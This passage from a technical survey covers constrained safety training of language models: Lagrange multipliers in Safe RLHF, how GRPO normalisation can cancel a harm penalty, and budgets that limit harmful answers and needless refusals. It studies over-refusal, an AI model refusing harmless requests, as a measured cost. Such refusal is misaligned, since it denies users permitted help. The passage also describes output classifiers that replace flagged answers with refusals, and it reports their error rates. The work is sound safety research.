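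The calculation needs a reference model that already gives enough safe answers, since it can only reweight the collected answers. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculated multiplier tended to be too high, especially for strict limits. The predictions and measurements used the same cost model, so their agreement shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the cost model measures harm correctly. The experiments covered only 7-billion-parameter models with one constraint.

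Later methods change other parts of Safe RLHF. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines multiplier updates with DPO to reduce the memory needed to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates, like those of Ding and colleagues, so that the last model converges. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation. That paper also describes other successors, including HC-RLHF, which requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

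### Multipliers in group-based training

Many developers now train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and this division can cancel the Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

Suppose the reward on a harmful prompt is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful, and the penalty is λp. A group has two answers, with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. With λ = 0, their scores are 0.9 and 0.5. Subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. With λ = 4, the scores are 0.5 and −1.5, but the advantages are still +1 and −1. Raising the multiplier λ by any amount therefore leaves the policy update unchanged. *Distributional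 Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes an algorithm, SAFETY-GRPO, whose reward is the negative of the weighted cost. With a single cost and the same division, its multiplier would also cancel.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyse the general case. When GRPO adds the reward and costs before standardising them, a signal that varies more within the group has more influence than its multiplier is meant to give it. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. They tested this method with Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in a valid format. The table gives the share of correct answers.

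| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

These constraints do not concern harm, but the same researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a limit of 1% on collisions and on leaving the drivable area. On difficult real test scenes, separate standardisation raised the share of plans that stayed within the drivable area from 88.7% to 92.8%, still short of the 99% required. PPO-Lagrangian avoided collisions in more scenes (98.6% compared with 95.7%) but made less progress along the route.

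*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) used GRPO to limit both harm and excessive caution in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text. The limits allow at most 10% of answers to harmful prompts to help with the request, and at most 10% of answers to harmless prompts to refuse. Averaging harm over harmful prompts alone prevents harmless prompts from diluting the average. Because the costs are probabilities, each limit is meant to be a rate an operator can understand.

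This works only if the scoring model gets the average right. Han's scorer, a 4-billion-parameter open model, ranked answers well but gave an average refusal probability of 18% on harmless prompts when the true rate was 2%. An error of 16 percentage points would make even a model that never refused appear to exceed the 10% limit. The multiplier for refusals therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare. Han corrected the scores with a map fitted to labelled training answers and used the corrected scores for the penalties and multiplier updates. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless ones. Both versions with limits standardise the reward and costs separately.

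| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Final λ for harm | Final λ for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | none | none |
| Limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

When Han instead combined reward and penalty before standardising, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harmful answers did not fall (10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a limit). The version with corrected scores refused at most 2% of 400 harmless prompts, compared with 4.0% of the 100 prompts in the table, and both figures are within the limit.

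The limit applies to the training prompts, so it guarantees little about other prompts. On HADES, a separate set of harmful requests with images, the corrected version reduced harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above 10%. In another test with a limit of 5%, 6.5% of answers to held-out prompts were harmful. The multiplier can also still grow too large. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for medical agents, caps the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable and acknowledges that this gives up any hard guarantee of meeting the limit.

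### Replacing a flagged answer

For a language model, the counterpart of fallback switching is a classifier that reads each finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful. The language model is the task policy, the classifier is the switching rule, and the standard refusal is the backup policy. This backup is much easier to build than a controller that must stop a moving robot, but it doesn't help the user, so each false alarm loses a useful answer. Dai and colleagues recommend checks before and after generation in addition to training, but they report results only for the trained models without these checks. A cost model they trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. This suggests that, as a switching rule on similar answers, it would be wrong about one time in seven, either letting a harmful answer through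 or refusing a safe one.
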